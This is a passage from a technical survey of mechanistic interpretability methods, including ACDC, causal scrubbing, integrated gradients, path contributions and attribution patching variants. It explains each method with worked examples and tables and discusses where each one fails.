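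The opposite error occurs when both components compute a + n, so the output is 2a + 2n. The noise now adds up instead of cancelling, and separate draws make it smaller on average. The table shows both cases for a = 1.

| Components | Normal run or shared draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| P = a + n, Q = a − n | always 2 | 0 in 25% of runs, 2 in 50%, 4 in 25% |
| P = a + n, Q = a + n | 0 in 50% of runs, 4 in 50% | 0 in 25% of runs, 2 in 50%, 4 in 25% |

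In the bottom row, the scrubbed network gives a clear answer more often than the real one. Redwood Research acknowledges this problem, noting that separate draws reduce the variance of a sum of correlated terms, which can make a hypothesis that ignores the correlation look more accurate than it is. A researcher can repair the hypothesis in the top row by stating that P and Q also carry n, since the replacement inputs must then agree on n too. But the researcher can't tell from a low score which correlation is missing.

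Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons for sharing the altered input. If a component is unimportant, rewriting it as the sum of several parts shouldn't make the parts important, and only a shared input guarantees this. A shared input also handles paths that cancel. If f₀(x) is close to −x on the relevant data, the path through f₀ and the path around it each appear important when patched alone, but patching both with the same input changes almost nothing. However, a shared input can hide this cancellation from someone who wants to know how the network works.

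### Searching for edges with ACDC

Path patching and causal scrubbing both need a hypothesis to test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) that searches for a circuit by removing edges. It measures damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let G be the full network, H the part that remains, and D(G, H) the average KL divergence between their predictions. The user chooses a threshold τ, and the algorithm runs as follows:

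1. Start with H equal to G, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, go through its incoming edges one by one. Remove an edge temporarily by giving the receiving component the sender's value from the altered run. Edges removed earlier stay removed.
3. If D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) is less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Stop after testing the incoming edges of every component, and return H.

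ACDC tests each edge once and never reconsiders a decision. It tests the first edge in an otherwise intact network and the last in one that has already lost most of its edges. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each increase the divergence by half the threshold would together increase it by 500 times the threshold.

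Each test requires running the model, so the search is slow on large networks. One search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on a single GPU, but searches that split each head into query, key and value and kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Later methods approximate the tests with gradients.

ACDC's best-known result, from 2023, is for sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. That circuit has 262 edges in this representation, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them.

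That run used a threshold of 0.01585 and measured damage by the probability of correct completions minus that of incorrect ones, instead of by the KL divergence. Over a range of thresholds, this measure did poorly at separating the manual circuit's edges from the rest. Its area under the curve was 0.461, compared with 0.853 for the KL divergence, where 1 is perfect separation and about 0.5 is random guessing. The 68-edge circuit is therefore weak evidence of how ACDC would perform with other settings.

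ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. If the measure is task performance, removing such a component improves the score, so ACDC always removes its edges. When ACDC used the logit difference on the IOI task, it never found the heads that lower the correct name's logit. With the KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that aren't in the known circuit.

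### Why the order of removal matters

Like Chen and colleagues' greedy search, ACDC removes whichever of two redundant edges it tests first. If the output is A OR B and ACDC starts with A, it removes A's edge and must then keep B's. This is better than testing each edge in the intact network, which would miss both, but the circuit still contains only one of the two causes. Either edge alone reproduces the output, so measuring the circuit's faithfulness won't reveal that the other is missing.

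The order can also determine how large the circuit is. Let the output be 1 if A is 1 or if B and C are both 1:

- If ACDC tests A first, it removes A and must then keep both B and C.
- If it tests B and C first, it removes both and keeps A.

Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they describe different computations. ACDC's default order goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, although the head numbers are arbitrary. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the order changed the results in one of its experiments.

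*MechRL* (2026) replaces the fixed procedure with an agent that learns by reinforcement learning which edges to remove. A single agent found faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it trained on, and for others without a new search. However, if two edges are redundant with each other, a reward for faithfulness doesn't favour either edge or encourage the agent to report both.

### Two objections to counterfactual tests

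*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that problems like these affect every method that removes something and checks whether the output changes. It draws on the philosophy of causation, where such tests have well-known counterexamples.

One objection is that the test misses causes that are each sufficient on their own. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have broken it. If only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither throw was a cause. A network can behave similarly without computing an exact OR. Suppose a neuron applies the logistic function, which levels off near 1, to the sum of −4 and two inputs of 8. Setting either input to 0 lowers the neuron's output by only 0.018, while setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.98.

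The two causes need not be active together. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads compensate when the main heads are ablated. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main component in such a case but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is partial, since with a perfect backup, ablating the main component would not change the output.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous sufficient causes in large language models, and that several causes of the same effect will often add together, so that each one makes a measurable difference. He still rejects the argument that missing a few components is acceptable, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these methods will systematically miss those kinds.

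Mueller's other objection is that causal dependence is not transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without it.

We can build this from a ReLU. Let x be 1 if there is a boulder and 0 otherwise, let B = x represent ducking, and let survival be 1 − ReLU(x − B). With the boulder, survival is 1. If we set B to 0 while x stays at 1, survival drops to 0. If we set x to 0 and let B recompute, survival is 1 again. Path patching would identify the path through B as important, because changing that path alone prevents the ducking but leaves the boulder. The total effect of x is zero because x also reaches the output directly.

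Two strong edges can also fail to form an effective path when no direct route exists. Suppose component B passes on two numbers, p and q. A sets p and K sets q, while C reads only p and D reads only q. The output is C + D. All the numbers are 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered run.

| Replacement | Drop in output |
|---|---|
| Edge A → B | 1 |
| Edge K → B | 1 |
| Edge B → C | 1 |
| Edge B → D | 1 |
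| Path A → B → C | 1 |
| Path K → B → D | 1 |
| Path A → B → D | 0 |
| Path K → B → C | 0 |

ACDC would keep all four edges at any threshold below these drops. The resulting circuit appears to contain four paths, although only two carry a signal. Path patching can distinguish these two from the others because it gives C and D separate copies of B. Attention heads and MLP blocks output vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so they have room for signals that pass through the same component without affecting one another.

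Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee transitivity from A through B to C. First, A must be able to produce every value that B can take. Second, every route from A to C must pass through B. The boulder example violates the second condition, and the example with p and q violates the first. Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most networks, because many components feed each neuron and many routes bypass it. The whole residual stream could be a bottleneck that satisfies both conditions, but it is too coarse to interpret.

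Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge as a local claim and assuming nothing about components that aren't directly connected. He also recommends keeping some components that affect a later part of the circuit but have little effect on the output. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier work had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but its circuit didn't show where the feature came from. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. He found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. He also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the texts he used. Keeping every local dependence would make circuits too large to understand, so he suggests using more varied data to filter out such features.

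For redundant causes, Mueller recommends both removing and activating each component, as *Navigating by Old Maps* does, and keeping it if either changes the behaviour. But testing components one at a time can still miss redundant causes. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1. Removing any one component leaves the other pair intact, and activating any one alone completes neither pair, so both tests miss all four. Finding them requires changing several components together. Mueller acknowledges that testing every combination is impossible and suggests greedy searches over sets of components, which researchers could first develop on small networks with known redundancy.

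## Path contributions from integrated gradients

Patching changes an activation in one large step, and the effects of separate patches may not add up to their combined effect. Integrated gradients splits the change in input into many small steps. The network is almost linear over each step, so the effects of its parts add up.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to divide a network's output among its inputs. They start from the problem that ordinary gradients can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

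Integrated gradients therefore uses the gradient at every point on the way. We choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and move from it to the actual input x in a straight line, x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 to 1. The contribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

which is the change in the input times the average gradient along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the input changes by 2, and the contribution is 1.

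These contributions are complete, meaning that they sum to the change in output between x′ and x. By the chain rule, df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line, and integrating both sides gives f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ. In practice, software averages the gradient over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300.

### Conductance

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extend the method to hidden neurons. The conductance of a neuron h is

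∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) (dh/dα) dα.

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron changes as the input moves along the line. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) show in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that applying integrated gradients directly to the hidden layer gives the same number. Standard software can do this, whereas the original implementation did not scale well.

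Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with the effect of removing filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) from an image classifier. Over 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with this effect, compared with 0.07 for a filter's activation and 0.92 for its activation times its gradient. They argue that this test favours activation times gradient, because removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient. They also trained small classifiers on the filters that each score ranked highest. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, it was 88% and 84%.

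Conductances can also be summed over groups of neurons. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this for groups it calls modes and divides each mode's contribution among the inputs.

### The contribution of one path

The gradient at any point on the line is a sum over paths, so we can split the integral in the same way. For a path p that runs from input i through hidden neurons h₁ to hₙ, the contribution is

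Cₚ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hₙ) ⋯ (∂h₂/∂h₁) (∂h₁/∂xᵢ) (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα,

where each factor is the slope of one component with respect to the component just before it on the path.

Take the earlier ReLU network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = 2h₁ + h₂. When x₂ rises from 1 to 4 while x₁ stays at 3, the output falls by 1. Freezing the gates at the starting input gave a change of −3, and freezing them at the final input gave +3. h₁ is on for the first two-thirds of the line between the two inputs, so the path from x₂ through h₁ contributes −2 × 3 × 2/3 = −4. The path through h₂ contributes 3, and the sum is −1. There is no separate term for the gate that closed, because the path through h₁ stops contributing when the gate closes.

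Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) used this quantity in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. Liu and colleagues call it Complete Path Contribution and acknowledge that the two definitions are equivalent. They add a rule for arbitrary sets of paths and an exact search for the strongest ones.

The proof that the contributions add up at every level takes only a few lines. At each point on the line, summing the products of slopes over all routes from the inputs to a neuron h gives dh/dα, and summing them over all routes from h to the output gives ∂y/∂h. A path through h consists of one route of each kind, so the contributions of all paths through h sum to

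∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) (dh/dα) dα,

which is the conductance of h. In the same way, the paths that use the edge from h to a neuron k sum to

∫₀¹ (∂y/∂k) (∂k/∂h) (dh/dα) dα.

Summing this over every k that h feeds gives the conductance of h again. In a network without skip connections, every path crosses each layer at exactly one neuron, so the conductances in any one layer sum to f(x) − f(x′). Conductances from different layers should not be added together, because that would count the same paths more than once.

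Lu and colleagues applied path contributions to an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in a memory. The task was to choose the right verb in sentences like "The boys behind the tree run". They used a baseline in which the subject's vector was replaced with the midpoint between its singular and plural forms, so only its grammatical number changed along the line. In every type of sentence, the same path through the memory made the largest positive contribution. In the longest sentences, which had 41,561 paths, that path contributed only 3% to 7% of the positive total.

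In removal tests by Lu and colleagues, the model needed this path to handle number, but the path alone recovered only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Without the path, accuracy fell to between 51% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept the path and set the other components to their average values, the model chose the right verb about 70% of the time, compared with 87% and 96% for the intact model on the two types of sentence tested. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the path accounts for most of the model's handling of number.

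### Dividing an interaction

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes d = a + b − ab. Component c computes ab, and d subtracts it from a + b. For inputs of 0 and 1, this function is an ordinary OR, although they describe it as an approximation to exclusive or. If we give each of the network's four paths its own copy of the input, as in path patching, the output is a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂.

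Let the baseline be a = b = 0 and the input a = b = 1, so that both equal α along the line. The slope of c with respect to a is b, and d subtracts c, so the contribution of the path from a through c is

∫₀¹ (−1) × α × 1 dα = −1/2.

The table compares the contributions with two patching effects. A path's effect when removed alone is the full output minus the output with only that path patched to the baseline. Its effect when kept alone is the output with every other path patched minus the output with all four patched.

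| Path | Contribution | Removed alone | Kept alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| b → c → d | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The output is 1. Removing either path through c makes the product zero, so the removal effects count the product twice. The product is also zero whenever only one of these paths is kept, so the other column never counts it. Path contributions count it once and give half to each path.

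The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a cost or payoff among players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how to calculate it. Here we start with every path patched to the baseline, restore the paths one at a time in a random order, and record how much each restoration changes the output. A path's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Of the two paths through c, the first to be restored changes nothing and the second changes the output by −1, so each averages −1/2. In every order, the changes sum to the total change in output, so the Shapley values do too.

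The Shapley value is a weighted average over contexts. With n paths, a context in which s of the other paths are restored has weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Liu and colleagues describe the Shapley value as the plain mean over contexts. The plain mean is also −1/2 here, but the plain means for all paths do not generally add up to the output change.

Path contributions equal Shapley values whenever the output is linear in each path's copy of the input while the other copies are held fixed. For example, if the output is the product of three copies that each go from 0 to 1, both methods give each path 1/3. Integrated gradients gives each path the integral of α² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. In the Shapley calculation, only the last copy restored changes the output, and each copy is last in a third of the orders.

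Integrated gradients and the Shapley method can disagree when a function has a threshold. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1, while the Shapley method gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. However, setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so an input can be necessary and still have a contribution of zero under integrated gradients. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

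Completeness alone therefore doesn't determine how to divide an output. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that further axioms single out integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that do single it out. Someone who prefers the Shapley answer for the minimum could still reject one of those axioms.

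Dividing an interaction between paths also doesn't remove it. Suppose we replace the product in the example so that the output is a₁ + b₁ − a₂/2 − b₂/2. All four contributions stay the same, but the paths no longer interact. Removing one of the two negative paths raises the output by 1/2, and removing both raises it by 1. In the original network, removing one raises the output by 1, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The contributions therefore can't predict what an intervention on one path will do.

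Path contributions handle some redundant causes better than removal. For Mueller's logistic neuron, setting either of the two inputs to 0 lowered the output by only 0.018. With a baseline where both are 0, integrated gradients gives each input a contribution of 0.49, because both rise together along the line from the baseline to the actual input. But a backup component that stays idle along the whole line gets a contribution of zero, because no point on the line disables the component it would replace.

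### Finding the strongest paths

At a single point on the line, a path's contribution is the product of the slopes along it, and the strongest path is easy to find. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients, adds the contributions of the paths that meet at each component. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) replaces this addition with a maximum, so the algorithm finds the strongest path in time proportional to the number of edges.

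Integration makes the problem harder, because a path can be strong at one point on the line and weak, or of the opposite sign, at another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a greedy search in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. BERT is a transformer that fills in missing words, and its graph of attention heads and skip connections had at least 10¹¹ paths for the sentences they studied. Their search starts with all paths from one word to the output and goes through the layers in order, keeping at each one the component that carries the most influence. It never revisits a choice, so it can miss the strongest path. About three-quarters of the steps it chose within layers were skip connections, which bypass the attention heads.

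Liu and colleagues give an exact search for the k paths with the largest absolute contributions:

1. Divide the line into points. For each neuron and each point t, calculate R(t), the largest absolute product of slopes on any route from that neuron to the output.
2. Start building paths from the inputs. For each partial path, let v(t) be its product of slopes so far, times the change in its input and the weight of point t in the integral.
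3. Give the partial path the bound Σₜ |v(t)| R(t), where R(t) belongs to the neuron it has reached. No completion of the path can have a larger absolute contribution.
4. Repeatedly take the entry with the highest value from a queue and extend it by every neuron in the next layer. Partial paths enter the queue with their bounds, and complete paths with their exact absolute contributions.
5. When a complete path reaches the front, return it. Stop after k paths.

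A complete path at the front is at least as strong as every path not yet returned, because its exact contribution is no smaller than any remaining bound. The search is fast only if the bounds are tight, so the method calculates them point by point. A partial path may carry a strong signal only near the baseline, while the routes that continue it are strong only near the input. Multiplying the two maxima would then greatly overestimate the path's contribution. The point-by-point bound can still be loose because it ignores signs and may use a different route at each point, so the method has no guarantee on its worst-case running time.

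Liu and colleagues tested the search on networks that classify handwritten digits. The largest, the 12-layer network mentioned earlier, has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths. The search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop, but memory use peaked at 80 GB on a machine with 36 GB, so the operating system had to compress data and move some to disk. In a three-layer network, they also tried building paths from the strongest edges or neurons in each layer. To include all the true top paths, the edge method had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested, and the neuron method about 10,000 times as many.

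### Cancellation between paths

A neuron can be very active and still contribute almost nothing to the output. Its downstream paths may all be weak, or they may be strong and cancel. Conductance doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures only the sum of the paths' contributions.

Liu and colleagues looked for a neuron in the first layer of a three-layer digit classifier that was active on at least 30% of images and generally mattered for the correct answer, but whose activation had little correlation with its contribution. The neuron they chose was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the logit for "3". It has 128 × 128 = 16,384 downstream paths to that logit. The positive and negative contributions of these paths were each about as large as when the neuron strongly affected the output, but here they nearly cancelled.

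They then repeated the analysis for all 128 neurons in that layer, with ten kinds of image and ten logits. They measured cancellation as the sum of absolute contributions divided by the absolute value of their sum. This ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for the edges leaving the same neurons, and networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same distributions. Splitting contributions more finely can never reduce the ratio, so only the size of the increase is informative.

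Liu and colleagues also measured how many paths, edges or neurons it takes to account for half of the output change. In the three-layer network, it took less than 0.1% of the paths, around 1% of the edges, or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. But the neurons give the shorter explanation by count, because 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons, while 0.1% of the network's roughly 1.6 billion paths is about 1.6 million.

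For transformers, Liu and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, which classifies photographs. They considered two blocks at a time and sorted paths by whether each path went through one of the 12 heads in each block or bypassed the heads. On 50 images of pill bottles, paths through heads in both block 3 and block 9 contributed little overall, but they included groups of positive and negative contributions that varied in size and sometimes in sign between images. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what the groups of heads represent.

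The third case was a convolutional network fitted to recordings from 36 mouse retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Its two hidden layers have 16 channels each, giving 256 channel-level paths to each cell's predicted firing rate. Across the cells, the absolute path contributions summed to a median of 6.2 times the net output, and negative contributions made up 45% of that total. In the cell examined most closely, the negative paths became active just as the positive ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition shapes the burst of firing rather than suppressing it steadily.

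Some of the retinal results match known biology. ON cells fire when light increases, and OFF cells fire when it decreases. The dominant pattern of path contributions was more similar within each type (average similarity 0.35) than between them (0.18). But the model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, partly because the recordings are noisy. The path contributions describe the model exactly, so their accuracy for the retina is limited by how well the model fits it.

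### Agreement with patching

Because contributions and patching effects can differ, Liu and colleagues compared them for the 100 strongest paths of the digit-classifier neuron. They patched each path in 3,001 contexts. In one context, they left the other 127 neurons in its layer unchanged. In the rest, they set each of those neurons to its baseline value with probability 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. The contributions closely followed the patching effects, with differences much smaller than many of the variations between contexts.

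Those contexts leave the chosen neuron's other paths untouched, so they don't test how its paths interact. Liu and colleagues partly tested this in a second experiment. For each combination of image class and logit, they patched all of the neuron's positive paths together, then all of its negative paths, and then all 16,384 paths. Each joint effect was close to the sum of the corresponding contributions. This is good evidence that large interactions did not distort the totals for this neuron, but the experiment covered only one neuron in a small network.

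### Baselines and scale

Path contributions explain a change from the baseline, so they can depend on which baseline is used. Liu and colleagues compared black, grey, white and average images as baselines for the same neuron. The positive and negative totals changed little, and the lists of the strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%. On a few images, however, nearly every path changed sign. In those cases the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two baselines, so it increased from one baseline to the image and decreased from the other.

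Text has no obvious baseline equivalent to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros, the BERT study used the vector for a masked word, and the LSTM study used the midpoint between singular and plural. Most points on the line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to actual words, so the average includes the network's behaviour on inputs that no text could produce. Liu and colleagues argue that patching has a similar problem, since one large replacement can push a network outside its normal operating range.

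The main obstacle to using the exact search on language models is memory. Storing the slopes between a single pair of layers in GPT-2 small at full resolution would take 2.5 terabytes. Recalculating the slopes during the search would save memory but take longer. The existing language-model tests avoid the problem by using coarser paths. The BERT study worked with whole word vectors and attention heads, and the LSTM study divided only one segment of its strongest path into individual neurons. None of these tests follows neuron-level paths through an entire large language model. EAP-IG, covered in the next section, applies integrated gradients to edges, which are far fewer than paths.

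## Faster estimates of replacement effects

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every replacement. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token text takes 120,000 runs. *Attribution Patching* estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which Nanda calculates is about 30,000 times faster.

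### Attribution patching

Let M(a) be the score we want to explain, such as the logit difference, when one component's activation is a and everything after it recomputes. If M were a straight line, its slope at one point would tell us the effect of any patch. Attribution patching treats M as if it were one:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

Here a is the activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ is its value in the other run. If the activation is a vector, we multiply each entry's change by its own slope and add the results. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. The procedure is:

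1. Run the model on the original and altered sentences and save the activations from both.
2. Backpropagate from the score in the run that receives the patches. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component.
3. Multiply each component's change in activation by its slope.

Nanda takes the slopes from the altered run, which estimates the effects of denoising. Slopes from the original run estimate the effects of noising.

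The estimate assumes local linearity, meaning that the slope stays the same all the way from a to a′. This assumption covers changes to one component at a time, not to several at once. Because all the slopes come from the same run, the estimates for the heads in one layer always sum to the estimate for their combined output, even when their true effects don't. Attribution scores therefore can't reveal interactions between components. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates, which researchers can then check by patching.

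In Nanda's tests on the IOI task, the estimates were close to the patching effects for individual heads and most whole blocks, but poor for the first MLP block and the whole residual stream. Layer normalisation is one reason. If a simplified version only divides a vector by its length, and the score is the first entry of the result, then replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0. But at (1, 0), a small step along the vector changes only its length, which the division removes, and a small sideways step leaves the first entry almost exactly at 1. Both slopes are zero, so the estimated effect is too. A single head usually makes up a small part of the residual stream, so patching it causes less of this error.

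### From components to edges

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extends the estimate to edges with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The edge from component u to component v carries u's output, so its score is the change in u's output times the slope of M with respect to v's input. EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds. ACDC's search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes, although on different hardware.

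Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. EAP best separated the circuit's edges from the other edges on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third.

EAP's scores were nevertheless poor estimates of the patching effects. When a small model completed the documentation of a Python function, R² was only 0.27, and Syed and colleagues infer that EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. For the edges with the largest errors, the task metric levelled off as the activation moved towards its altered value, while the estimate assumed it would keep changing at its initial rate. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

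### When the slope starts at zero

Both kinds of error occur with the function from the previous section, f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose a is 2 in the original run and 0 in the altered run.

| Patch | True change | Slope at the start | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, 2 → 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising, 0 → 2 | +1 | 1 | +2 |

Noising starts on the flat part, so the estimate misses the effect completely, while denoising starts on the slope and gives an estimate twice the true effect.

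The KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. It can't be negative and is zero for the original run, so that run is at a minimum, where every slope is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference instead.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov address the problem with EAP-IG, which they introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). EAP-IG borrows from integrated gradients and averages the slope over m points between the two sentences. Let z and z′ be the token vectors of the original and altered sentences. The score of the edge from u to v is

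(u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂v, with the slopes taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, m.

In the saturated example, the score approaches the correct value of −1 as m increases. With m = 1, the only point is the original sentence, so EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on the task of completing a range of years, but more than two gave similarly faithful circuits on all three tasks. They settled on five, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the slopes at the middle of each step instead of the end, so the error from using a finite number of steps, m, shrinks in proportion to 1/m² instead of 1/m.

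Adding steps doesn't make EAP-IG converge to the patching effect, because its sample points lie on a straight line between the inputs, and the activations need not move in a straight line. Suppose a network computes u = x² and M = u², and x goes from 1 to 0. The true change in M is −1. The slope of M with respect to u is 2u = 2x², which averages 2/3 along the line, so EAP-IG gives −2/3 even with infinitely many steps. Conductance gives −1 because it follows how u changes along the line, whereas EAP-IG uses only the total change in u and so loses completeness. *MIB* (2025) describes a variant that interpolates the activations themselves, which gives the correct value in this example but requires separate runs for each layer.

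Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that EAP-IG's scores don't accurately match patching effects, even though its circuits are faithful. A later variant, EAP-GP, is meant to reduce the remaining saturation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that EAP-GP did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both models it tested.

### Saturated attention and cancelling slopes

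In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in the attention softmax. If a head splits its attention between two positions, its weight on one of them is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Suppose a patch moves this difference from 8 to −8. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, but the slope at 8 is so small that attribution patching estimates a fall of only 0.005.

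The other source of error is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later components. Let M = u − ReLU(u − 1/2), with u equal to 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered run. At u = 1, the direct route has slope 1 and the route through the ReLU has slope −1, so the estimate is 0. The true drop is 1/2, because the ReLU stops offsetting the direct route once u falls below 1/2.

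Their improved method, AtP*, makes one change for each problem. When it patches a query or key, it recalculates the attention weights instead of relying on the softmax's slope. To address cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. In the example, blocking the ReLU gives an estimate of 1, which is too large but no longer hides the component. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching was significantly better than the other fast approximations they tested, and that AtP* improved on it. They also give a way to bound the probability that AtP* has still missed something.

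### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let δ = a′ − a, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Then

M(a′) − M(a) = ∂M/∂a · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first of these terms. Including the second leaves an error of at most L|δ|³/6 if the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the patch. Calculating the full Hessian of a large activation would take a lot of compute, but the correction uses only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass provides. On Pythia 410M, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the correction raised the time per text from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

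The correction works well for short patches and can fail for long ones. The table shows both cases for M(a) = a³.

| Patch | True change | Attribution patching | With correction | Correction in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 1 → −1 | −2 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

On the longer patch, the correction overshoots and doubles the error. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In both rows of the table, using two steps instead of one cuts the corrected estimate's error to a quarter.

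They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A high score means curvature could change the estimate substantially. In the table, the scores are 1 for the short patch and 2 for the long one. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, correcting only components with scores of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The score is less precise as a warning of large errors. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

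A single correction doesn't help when the function is flat at the starting point. At a = 2, the saturated function has zero slope and curvature, so both terms of the estimate are zero. Zhang and Wang flag any component whose first-order estimate is exactly zero, but only the multi-step version can reach the part of the function that isn't flat.

The main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The IOI tests swap names, and the factual tests replace one word of the prompt with a random token.

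| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
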